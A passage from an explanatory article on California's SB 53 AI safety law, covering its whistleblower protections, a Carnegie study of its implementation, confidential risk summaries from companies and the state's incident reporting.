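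Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower clause. He said that if too many people were eligible, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that companies were worried about their trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable for disclosures to journalists, but much weaker for a confidential report to the attorney general, which a contractor could make without telling a rival anything.

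Wiener has called SB 53 a bold step because it protects people who report unsafe practices that may not be illegal. The Public Press found that laws in other industries had protected such reports for years. It also points out that SB 53 protects salary and benefits but has no provision for employees who lose their shares. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or lose all their equity. A lawsuit over lost wages might do little for someone whose shares were worth far more.

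### Results that are too early or too secret to judge

*Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, is the most detailed study of how California is carrying out SB 53. It treats the law as a way of gathering evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices, officials check the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

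Some contributors have since taken jobs with organisations affected by the law. One now works for California's emergency office and another for Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and had earlier joined Kokotajlo in proposing public notices of new capabilities, is now at OpenAI. Their experience is useful, but readers should consider these jobs when weighing the report's generally favourable view of SB 53.

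Outsiders can't tell how much evidence the law has produced, because companies send the state their summaries of internal-use risks in confidence. The summaries may be thorough or nearly empty. OpenAI may have mentioned the irregular activity in May in one of them, which would have warned officials before the attack, or it may have left it out. A legislature could clear up some of this without exposing secrets by requiring the state to publish which companies filed on time and how often officials asked for more detail.

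In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge a law that had been in force for a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Ten months later, it is still too soon to know whether the threat of a penalty makes companies more careful. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models are even newer.

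California's emergency office must also publish annual figures on critical safety incidents from January 2027. A first figure of zero could mean that no serious incidents occurred, that companies failed to report them, or that the reporting threshold was too high to include them. The Hugging Face attack makes the last explanation quite plausible.
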